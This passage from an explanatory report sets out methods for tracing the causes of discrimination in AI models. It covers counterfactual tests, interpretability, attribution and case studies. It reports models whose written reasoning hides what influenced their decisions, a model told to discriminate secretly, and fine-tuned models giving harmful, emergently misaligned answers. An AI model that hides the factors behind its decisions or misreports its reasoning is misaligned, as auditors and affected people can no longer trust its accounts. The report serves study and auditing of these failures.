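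In a similar comparison, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 differed internally from its base model most sharply on topics that are politically sensitive in China, while Meta's Llama 2 showed no such pattern. The paper attributed the difference to Qwen's post-training but did not conclude that anyone had introduced it deliberately.

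Bias may also come from more than one stage of training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the overall proportion of bias was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 51.5% at the end of post-training. A court that asked only whether the base model was biased would find that it was, but would miss the later increase.

Comparing two models that went through the same training stages with different material is more informative. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options, which is unrelated to protected traits, through the training of two Olmo models. In one, the bias jumped during preference training, when a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the other, the bias hardly changed at that stage. The first model's pairs were ranked by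 how an assistant should behave in conversation, and the second's by the quality of reasoning. The content of the pairs was therefore the likely source, so an investigator would know to ask for the records of those pairs.

Outsiders could run a before-and-after test on R1, because DeepSeek has published the base model R1 was built from. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so the tester might give it the opening lines of a program, with a comment naming the customer, and let it write the rest. The tester would need to use the same format for R1, because a change of format could itself produce a gap.

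Another useful comparison is between an existing Llama model and the smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek made by training that model on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested the smaller version and found largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. But it published no flaw rates by customer for the Western models it tested, so the comparison lacks figures for the original Llama model. If that model has no gap in flaw rates between customers, the smaller version must have acquired the gap from R1's answers, and could have done so without any bulk training by DeepSeek. The comparison wouldn't explain how R1 itself acquired the gap.

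### Comparing languages and developers

Differences between languages are hard to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures in several languages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, as one would expect from domestic censorship. But DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, while GPT and Claude refused more often in Chinese, and an order from Beijing does not obviously explain either pattern. Some of the answers counted as refusals stated only that the model had no information about the person. Those would reflect a gap in the training data, so a tester should count them separately.

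Comparing developers has a similar weakness. Chinese and American models differ in the rules their developers face, but also in training data, design and their developers' other choices. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, conclude that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of regulation. In their tests of ten models, the overall difference in political refusals depended on which models they included. Booz Allen's results are also hard to explain by Chinese rules alone, because Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for US government agencies and Kimi K2.5, also a Chinese model, did not.

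When models from many developers share a bias, that can make a secret order by one developer an unlikely cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models from several developers. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities, so a fault peculiar to one developer is an unlikely explanation. Safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but the study had no direct evidence of this. A clean test would compare a base model with a finished version that differed only in post-training.

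Comparing versions of one model avoids many of these problems if someone kept the old versions. A company can change a hosted model without notice, so a person who suspects discrimination should save the model's answers and their dates right away.

### Changing the place or the group

Testing one model with requests that differ only in who or what they concern is often more informative. Liu and colleagues gave models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the requests set in China. General caution about politics can't explain the difference, because the requested activity was the same in every setting.

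Liu and colleagues then varied whether a request involved collective action and whether it supported or opposed the government. Collective action mattered more. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse help with mobilising people even when the activity was peaceful and pro-government. This pattern is hard to explain by learned hostility to dissidents alone, but it matches research finding that Chinese censors particularly target anything that could bring people together. It is good evidence of an order to censor, but not conclusive, because a model could also learn the censors' priorities from text they had already filtered. The researchers don't claim to know which stage of training was responsible.

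Nobody appears to have run the same design on the security of generated code. For R1, a tester could request the same control system for Tibet, a fictional province and a poor, remote region of another country. Weak code for the remote region would suggest skewed data. The tester also needs customers that are disliked but of no political interest to China. Islamic State is unsuitable because China bans it, and any violent group is unsuitable because ordinary safety training could affect the answers. Tobacco companies and payday lenders would be better choices because they are unpopular but lawful.

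### Combining the results

Investigators will often have several results that support different causes. They can combine these results using Bayes' rule. For each new result, they multiply each cause's current probability by the chance of seeing that result if that cause were the true one, then rescale the three products to add up to 100%.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates for R1. The three causes start out equally likely. The first test finds no gap in the model before post-training. The second finds that equally disliked groups that are not politically sensitive also get worse results.

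| | Directive | Skewed data | Model inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of the first result under this cause | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the first result | 57% | 7% | 36% |
| Chance of the second result under this cause | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability after both results | 17% | 7% | 76% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, the directive's probability after the first step is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.57. In the second step, the products are 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.057 for the directive, 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.021 for skewed data and 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.25 for model inference. The directive's share of the total is about 17%.

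A judge who saw only the first result would have found a directive more likely than not, but the second result reverses that finding. A party could therefore win by running only the test likely to help its case, even when one more test would have reversed the outcome.

The conclusion also depends on the figures chosen. Someone who initially gave a directive a probability of just over 70%, and split the rest equally among the other causes, would still think a directive more likely than not after both results. The 0.1 for skewed data in the first test may be too low, because post-training material can be skewed too, as the Olmo example suggests. Raising it to 0.4 would leave the directive at 47% after the first result, too low to support a finding that the second result could reverse.

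The calculation also assumes a single cause, but CrowdStrike's explanation combines two, an order to conform and a side effect that nobody ordered. Suppose this combination is added as a fourth possibility, as likely as the others at the start, with a 0.8 chance of the first result and a 0.4 chance of the second. Model inference then ends at 45%, the combination at 41%, the directive alone at 10% and skewed data at 4%, so no single explanation is more likely than not.

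### Company records

Outside tests can make an order more or less likely, but company records may contain the order itself. Legal powers to obtain them vary. The most useful ones are:

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt history | The wording of an instruction, and when someone added it | Anything the model learned in training, or instructions another company added |
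| Instructions to human raters | Whether the company told raters to mark down certain answers | How raters applied the instructions, or what the model generalised from their ratings |
| Behaviour specifications, which set out how the model should act | What conduct the company wanted, including topics to avoid | Whether the model complies, or whether there were unwritten orders |
| Data filters | What material the company removed, and by what rule | Whether the removal caused the gap |
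| Internal test results | What the company knew about the gap, and when | Why the gap exists, or how untested groups fare |
| Change logs | What changed shortly before the gap appeared | Whether that change caused it |

Investigators should review the examples used in post-training alongside the instructions to raters, because a neutral instruction can still produce skewed examples. The best way to check a logged change is to reverse it and repeat the test. If the gap disappears, the change was probably responsible, although the log may not explain why the company made it.

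If a company's records don't show an instruction, that is weak evidence that nobody gave one, particularly if the company chose which records to publish. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the fault to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. A good change log provides this kind of detail, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that some of the wording xAI blamed was absent from the prompt history it had published. xAI updated that history by hand, so an outsider who relied on it would have missed that wording.

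Different companies also hold different records. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that employers often receive only a summary of how a hiring tool works, while the vendor sees little of how the tool performs on a particular employer's applicants. An investigator who asks only the employer may not learn the cause, even if the employer answers honestly.

### Cases in which a cause became known

The best-known directive also involved Grok. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and got the same topic. A chatbot's replies normally vary, but these made nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer (Newsday, 2025). xAI then said that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok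 to give a specific response on a political topic.

Outsiders could check part of this account. The replies appeared on the day xAI gave for the change, and an instruction explained them much better than skewed data, which would be unlikely to bring up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. But outsiders had only xAI's word about the employee's identity and motive, and CNN reported that the company did not name the person. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on, but current prompts don't show what a deleted instruction contained. xAI's explanation was also incomplete, because Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll too, and The Decoder (2025) reported at the time that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

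An incident three months earlier was easier to verify because xAI let users read Grok's system prompt. Users found the cause before the company explained it: an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said the company had removed it, according to Fortune (2025).

Grok is also a documented case of a model inferring whose views to consult. In July 2025, Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and it searched for Musk's posts before answering (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). The system prompt, which Grok would repeat on request, contained no instruction to do this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok no longer looked up Musk. He guessed that Grok was using its knowledge that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. Four days later, xAI gave essentially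 the same explanation. Outsiders could check the prompt and the behaviour, but not whether something in training had encouraged it.

Google's trouble with Gemini in February 2024 came closer to a discrimination case than any of these Grok incidents. Gemini's image generator produced inaccurate historical images and refused some requests for pictures of particular groups, and Google paused its generation of images of people. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two reasons. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

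The first reason is a directive, although its purpose was to include people. The second looks like model inference. Users could see the faulty images and refusals, but they could not inspect the tuning. The word "tuned" doesn't make clear whether Google had changed the weights, the instructions or both, which would matter in deciding whether a company using the model could have fixed the problem.

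Amazon's recruiting tool is the standard example of skewed data, but the cause of its bias is the least verifiable of all. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. They told Reuters that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the tool neutral to those terms but couldn't be sure it would not find other ways to discriminate, and later disbanded the team. The company declined to discuss the technical problems. It said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

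Whether a shortage of women's résumés is enough to make a system mark women down depends on what the system is trained to do. If Amazon trained its tool to look for résumés resembling past ones, the shortage alone could be enough. If Amazon trained it to predict who got hired, and women were hired at the same rate as men, there would be no penalty to learn. It is unclear from Dastin's report which approach Amazon used, and Amazon never released the tool, so outsiders could not run any of these tests on it.

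## Looking inside the model for use of a protected trait

An examiner who has a model's weights can also study what the model computes between receiving a request and answering it, which researchers call **interpretability**. This can help show whether a protected trait affected a decision, which is a narrower question than what caused the discrimination.

A counterfactual test can answer part of this narrower question by showing that the name on a résumé changed the decision. But a name can suggest class, age or nationality as well as race, and a tester can't change some cues, such as an applicant's college, without also changing relevant facts about the applicant's education. An internal test can help show whether such a cue affects the decision through race or through something else.

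### From a probe to an intervention

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called **activations**. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the activations depend on the text. An examiner can look for a trait in them as follows:

1. Run the model on many pairs of inputs that differ only in the trait, such as the same loan application from a man and from a woman, and record the activations.
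2. Train a **probe**, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. Check it on inputs that played no part in its training.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives the **direction** that encodes the trait.
4. Change the activations along that direction while the model makes its decisions. **Ablation** removes the difference between the groups, and **steering** pushes the activations towards one group.
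5. Compare the decisions with those of the unedited model. Repeat the edit with random directions of the same size, because any large change to the activations can alter a decision.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. A model that writes a rejection letter about a female applicant needs to keep track of her sex to choose the right pronoun, even if her sex had no effect on the rejection. Only the intervention in step 4 tests whether the model uses the information in its decision.

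Ablation is a short calculation. Let v be the activations at one point in the model, u the direction (scaled to length 1) and b a neutral value halfway between the two groups' averages. The edited activations are:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The product v · u measures how far the activations point in the trait's direction. Suppose it averages 4 for Black applicants and −2 for white applicants, so that b is 1. For an application with a value of 4.5, the edit subtracts 3.5. For one with a value of −2, it adds 3. Both values are now 1, and the rest of the activations stay the same. If the model treated the two applications differently because of this value, the difference in treatment should disappear.

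Steering adds a multiple of u instead. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a steering test for credit decisions. The test pushes applications towards the average for either Black or white applicants and counts how many decisions change. If the model treats race symmetrically, the counts should be similar in both directions.

Internal differences between groups do not always lead to different outcomes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction that encoded expertise and showed that steering along it changed hiring rates. Candidates of different races and genders scored differently on this direction, but the models hired them at rates that did not differ significantly. A claimant could not use the internal scores alone to show that anyone lost a job, although a company might treat them as a warning.

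*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that reading activations is a poor substitute for an experiment. In the study, an AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could use one of three tools that translate activations into descriptions, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. The study excluded steering and other interventions because an agent could have used them to find out the answer instead of predicting it.

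### The hiring experiment

The best-known application of these methods to discrimination is Karvonen and Marks's (2025) hiring experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, using about 110 real résumés and changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

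With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added a real company's name, job locations and a description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's race gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, so the likely claimants would be white or male. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted the company's statements about diversity. Auditors should therefore test a hiring model with the employer's full prompt, since a simplified one can hide the bias.

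The researchers then applied the ablation formula to the four models whose weights were available. They found the race and gender directions using a separate set of synthetic scenarios, and neutralised both at every layer while the models processed the real résumés. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 points. Because the directions came from different material, the edit can't have worked merely by fitting quirks of these résumés.

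In another test, they removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the same edit greatly reduced the gap. These colleges may also differ in prestige, so the gap alone was weak evidence that race mattered. But the edit was built from race labels in other material, so its success makes race a much more likely explanation.

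However, the edit also changed other things:

| Model | Change in score on a general knowledge test | Share of applicants accepted, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 points | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 points | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 points | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 points | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B. If the edit raises the less favoured half of applicants to the level of the other half, the overall acceptance rate rises by half the gap. Even 12-point gaps in both race and gender would explain a rise of only 12 points (6 from each), and this model's rate rose by 13.5. The edit probably changed something besides race and gender. An opposing expert could argue that this other change, rather than the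 removal of race, closed the gap. The random directions in step 5 would help answer that objection.

### Results that do not carry over

A direction that works in one setting may fail in another. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt had a different format. Karvonen and Marks's own edit carried over much better, but they tested it only on hiring, with two races and two genders.

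The choice of dataset for finding the direction can reverse the result. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) measured racial bias in university admissions decisions by Llama-3.1-8B, using race directions from two datasets. One gave a bias score of −0.15 and the other +0.25, although the directions were fairly similar (a cosine of 0.84, where 1 means identical). For another model, Ministral-8B, both directions gave negative scores, while tests that changed the applicant's name or stated race gave positive ones. An expert who tried only one method could have reported bias with the wrong sign.

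An edit can also change a model's output without removing the trait. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), steering Llama-2-7B towards the opposite gender made words of that gender the more likely choice in 92.6% of cases. But new probes could then recover the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. If a decision stays the same after such an edit, the trait may still have influenced it by another route. An unchanged decision is therefore weaker evidence that the model did not use the trait than a changed decision is that it did.

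Results for race may not hold for other traits either. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested models' hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates. But they selected disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled candidates.

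The study also measured how post-training changed each trait's contribution to the decision inside Olmo-3-32B. For disability, the change was negative at the final layer (−0.083) but positive when averaged across all layers (+0.049). Disability did worse than race and gender on both measures, which was the study's point. But if two experts each reported only one figure, and not the same one, they could disagree about whether post-training hurt or helped disabled candidates.

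### The model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning without special tools, but it is less reliable evidence of why a model made a decision than it appears to be.

R1, for example, sometimes planned code for Falun Gong before refusing to write it. In reasoning that CrowdStrike published, R1 wrote that Falun Gong was a "sensitive group", but then wrote that the user wanted technical help and turned to the technical details. This is good evidence that R1 had identified the group as sensitive, but weaker evidence of why it refused, because the reasoning had moved towards helping. An examiner could delete the sentence about the sensitive group, have R1 continue from the edited reasoning many times, and count the refusals. If R1 still refused as often, the deleted sentence was not the cause of the refusals.

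More often, the reasoning doesn't mention the trait. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its reasoning never acknowledged either. The model accepted one résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" but rejected it under the name "Todd Baker". It called Williams's skills from government work transferable, but counted Baker's government and military experience against him. A judge who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

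*Biases in the Blind Spot* reports a similar result for religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the others, it could describe the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem for one applicant and an acceptable risk for the other.

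Models vary widely in how often their reasoning omits what influenced an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. Acknowledgements were much more common in the reasoning (about 87.5%) than in the final answers (about 28.6%), so a company that saves only the final answers may lose most of this evidence.

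Hints are also easier to notice than the cues in a typical discrimination case. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and otherwise the model had to infer it from emails or browsing history. When the models tailored their answers to a preference, all 15 were less likely to say so if they had inferred it than if the summary had stated it. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference. A name on a résumé is also an indirect cue, so models may also be less likely to mention what they infer from it, although political preferences are not the same as race or sex.

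A model's failure to mention a trait is therefore very weak evidence that it ignored the trait. An explicit mention is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race far more often than other models, and sometimes called it irrelevant to the loan. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for treating a model's account of itself as evidence. An examiner must identify the internal state the account describes without relying on the account, then change that state while keeping the prompt the same. In a discrimination case, the examiner would have to find and edit the trait's direction before relying on what the model wrote about the trait.

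### Traits the model has inferred

A model can infer a trait that the company using it does not record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic data on 6,000 loan accounts. An AI agent services the loans and proposes adverse actions, such as freezing an account. The agent has no field for sex, but it infers each customer's sex from their name and is right 85% of the time. It labels 902 customers wrongly, and 314 of them face an adverse action.

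The simulated agent proposed adverse actions for 36.9% of the customers it took for women and 31.2% of those it took for men. That alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups might differ in risk. The accounts were therefore divided into ten bands by risk score, and customers were compared within each band. On average, the rate of proposed adverse actions was 6 percentage points higher for customers labelled as women. This bias had been built into the data, and the test recovered its size almost exactly.

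Many of the 314 customers who faced adverse actions would have faced them even with the correct label, so fewer than 314 were harmed by a wrong one. If half of the wrong labels were men labeled as women, a 6-point increase in the adverse action rate would account for about 27 extra adverse actions among those 451 men. Women labeled as men would have avoided a similar number.

An audit based on customers' actual sex would also understate the bias. If the agent misidentifies the sex of 15% of men and 15% of women, a 6-point gap by inferred sex becomes about 4.2 points by actual sex (6 × (0.85 − 0.15)). An auditor should compare outcomes by both inferred and actual sex. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a decision based on an inferred trait is discrimination on that ground even if the inference is wrong. The UK's Equality Act already covers people who suffer discrimination because of a characteristic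 others believe they have.

This audit works only if the agent writes its guess about the customer's sex in its reasoning, which models often fail to do. With access to the weights, an examiner could train a probe to recover the guess from the activations, then remove the direction the probe found. If the gap within each risk band disappeared, that would be evidence that the agent had used the guess. But the examiner would first need a set of names with known or commonly assumed sexes, and mistakes in that set would carry over into the probe.

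### Using internal evidence in court

US federal courts decide whether to admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019) explains that under the older *Frye* test, courts considered whether the scientific community generally accepted a method. Under *Daubert*, judges also consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong results and whether there are standards for using it. The party offering the expert must show that the evidence more likely than not meets Rule 702's requirements. EU countries apply their own rules on expert evidence, and their judges generally have more freedom to decide how much weight to give it.

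The intervention method is testable because it makes a prediction that can fail. Its error rate is a bigger problem, because measuring it would require giving examiners a mixture of biased and unbiased models, without saying which were which, and counting the mistakes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* ran a similar check on its test for hidden bias, which works from outside the model. The researchers instructed a model to discriminate secretly in 40 trials, and the test detected the bias in 34 of them. In 40 more trials the model stated its bias openly, and the test never classified this as hidden bias. A defendant would want to know how often the test flags an unbiased model as biased, but the trials don't show this because none of the 80 used an unbiased model.

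Even a good result on planted biases might not apply to real cases. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, three tools did not help with behaviours that had arisen naturally, although all three had been useful in earlier exercises where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour.

An opposing expert should also be able to repeat the analysis and reach the same conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this for circuit discovery, a method that looks for the internal connections responsible for a behaviour. He analysed one small model on one simple language task, using thousands of combinations of settings that other researchers had published. Two analyses chosen at random gave different explanations 73.2% of the time. The most common explanation placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common in the late layers.

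Mahale does not conclude that the method is worthless, since the circuits it found were more consistent than random ones of the same size. His study provides little direct evidence about steering and ablation, which test whether a decision changes, not where in the model it arises. But the conflicting race scores for Llama-3.1-8B show that steering has a similar weakness. Mahale suggests accepting an explanation only if a large majority of reasonable analyses agree on it. His most lenient threshold is 80%, and in his own test 41% of the analyses agreed on the most common explanation.

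A court could reduce the problem by having both experts agree, before either sees a result, on the data used to find the direction, the layers to edit, the strength of the edit and the measure of success. They should use at least two datasets to find the direction, include random directions for comparison and report every result. Both experts would also need access to the same weights, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed. At present, internal evidence is most persuasive when it agrees with a counterfactual test on the same decisions, and a judge should be wary of an expert who relies on internal evidence alone.

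Different rules may apply if a party offers a model's output, such as its own explanation of a rejection, without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would require such evidence to meet a reliability standard equivalent to *Daubert*'s, according to *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The relevant committee approved the proposal for public comment in June 2025. Because models often omit what influenced them, it should be difficult to show that an unsupported explanation meets that standard.

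Even a perfectly reliable internal test could show only that a trait caused an output, not what any person intended. Suppose an examiner removed the direction for Falun Gong from R1 and the refusals stopped. That would be strong evidence that R1 refused because of the group, but the result could be the same whether DeepSeek had ordered the refusals or R1 had learned them from censored text. Whether the model's use of a trait can itself count as intent is a legal question.

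## Tracing the behaviour to training data or a training decision

If the fault lies in a model's weights, an examiner looking for its origin has to trace it back through training, which can involve trillions of words of text followed by several rounds of post-training. The available methods range from searching the text to repeating the training, and those that need less computation give weaker evidence.

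### Searching the training data

The easiest method is to search the training data for text that matches the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo models by finding training documents that contain parts of an answer word for word. The examiner needs the complete training data, which few developers publish. Of the three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), only Olmo 3 also had public post-training data and intermediate versions.

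An exact search misses reworded text and code with renamed variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on renamed code when passages were longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words). Each new name splits the passage into short pieces that many documents share. A search for the source of R1's flawed PayPal code could therefore fail even if DeepSeek opened its training data.

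*Deep and shallow biases in language models* traced a few biases to a single training example, but for the large majority no example stood out, and the cause was probably spread over many. Failing to find a responsible example is therefore poor evidence that the training data didn't cause a bias. Finding a matching document also proves little, because the model might have behaved the same way without it.

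### Estimating influence

**Influence functions** estimate how much an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. In simplified form:

influence of example i ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ g(i)

Here g(i) is a list of numbers, one per weight, that show how to adjust the weights to make the example more likely, and g(output) is the same list for the output under investigation. H describes how sharply the training error rises when the weights change, and H⁻¹ uses this to convert a push on the weights into the resulting change. If the example and the output push the weights in similar directions, the influence is positive, which means the example made the output more likely.

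Suppose a model's only weight is the average of ten loan scores. The average is 50, and one applicant scored 5. The approximation formula predicts that removing this score would raise the average by (50 − 5)/10 = 4.5. The true rise is (50 − 5)/9 = 5, because only nine scores remain.

The error can be far larger in a language model. H has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it exactly for a model with billions of weights. Researchers instead use approximations such as EK-FAC, which *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes. The formula also assumes that training has settled and that the change to the data is small, but removing a whole dataset is a large change. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted the data.

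In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) look for the training texts that influenced an output. They train the model slightly towards and away from that output, then check which training texts become more or less likely. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

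All these estimates require the weights, the training data and a lot of computing power. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. A court that admits such an estimate should at least ask which other methods the expert tried.

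### Comparing checkpoints and models

Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, called **checkpoints**. Running the same counterfactual test on each checkpoint shows when a gap appeared, as it did for age bias in Olmo. The examiner needs the checkpoints and a record of what the model was trained on between them.

However, earlier stages of training can contribute to a behaviour that appears only after a later one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) gave models further training on a narrow set of examples, after which the models answered some unrelated questions badly. The models' activations before this training could predict which questions they would answer badly. The last stage triggered the behaviour, but earlier stages influenced where it appeared, so an examiner who blamed only the last stage could miss part of the explanation.

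If there are no checkpoints, an examiner can compare the internals of two finished models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes training a program to represent two models' activations with a common set of features, while reserving some features for each model alone. The method requires both sets of weights but no training data. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that was absent from Meta's Llama. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how much Qwen censored topics sensitive in China.

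The researchers found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model when they compared it with an OpenAI model. DeepSeek had built this model by training a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on R1's answers. The feature could have come from Alibaba's model or from DeepSeek's training, and a comparison with an OpenAI model can't show which. An examiner would have to compare the DeepSeek model with the Qwen model it started from. The method also produces false positives. In an artificial test with known answers, it found more of the real differences than older versions did, but generally also reported more false ones.

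### Retraining without the suspect data

The most convincing method is to retrain the model without the suspect data and repeat the counterfactual test. This requires the data, the training code and enough hardware, so in practice only the developer can do it for a large model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) suspected that certain kinds of web document had contributed to harmful behaviour in four fairly small models. They could have tested this directly by removing or adding such documents during bulk training, but they could not afford to. Repeating only the post-training is much cheaper.

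Even retraining the model without the suspect data can give misleading results. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so a reliable comparison requires several runs with the suspect data and several without it. The discrimination may also persist because the model learned the same pattern from other data, in which case the suspect data may have been sufficient to cause the harm without being necessary.

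### Emergent misalignment

These methods look for data that resemble the harm, but a model can learn to do harm from data about something else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. The researchers called this **emergent misalignment**.

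They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The educational version is the more informative control because its code has the same flaws and only the reason for writing it differs. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the model must have picked up something from the context. The secure-code control is looser because it shares less than 5% of its requests with the insecure set.

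Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields. Answers that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous had already been removed from the harmful advice, so data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

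The effect extends to discrimination. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on insecure code and gave them questions that invite a stereotyped guess about a person when the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. On average, the rate of stereotyped answers rose by 18% of the gap between its starting point and 100%, so a model that began at 10% would end at about 26%. The usual eight questions showed no misalignment in these models, so a developer that ran only those questions would have missed the change.

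This result rests on one training run per model, and some wrong answers may reflect lost ability rather than prejudice. The average shift in discrimination across 13 harmful datasets also differed widely between models. It was 0.70 for Ministral-3-14B and about zero for Qwen3.8-27B, so the same data can do serious harm in one company's model and have little or no effect in another's.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found what they called a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In this account, the model learns about villainous characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes it act like one.

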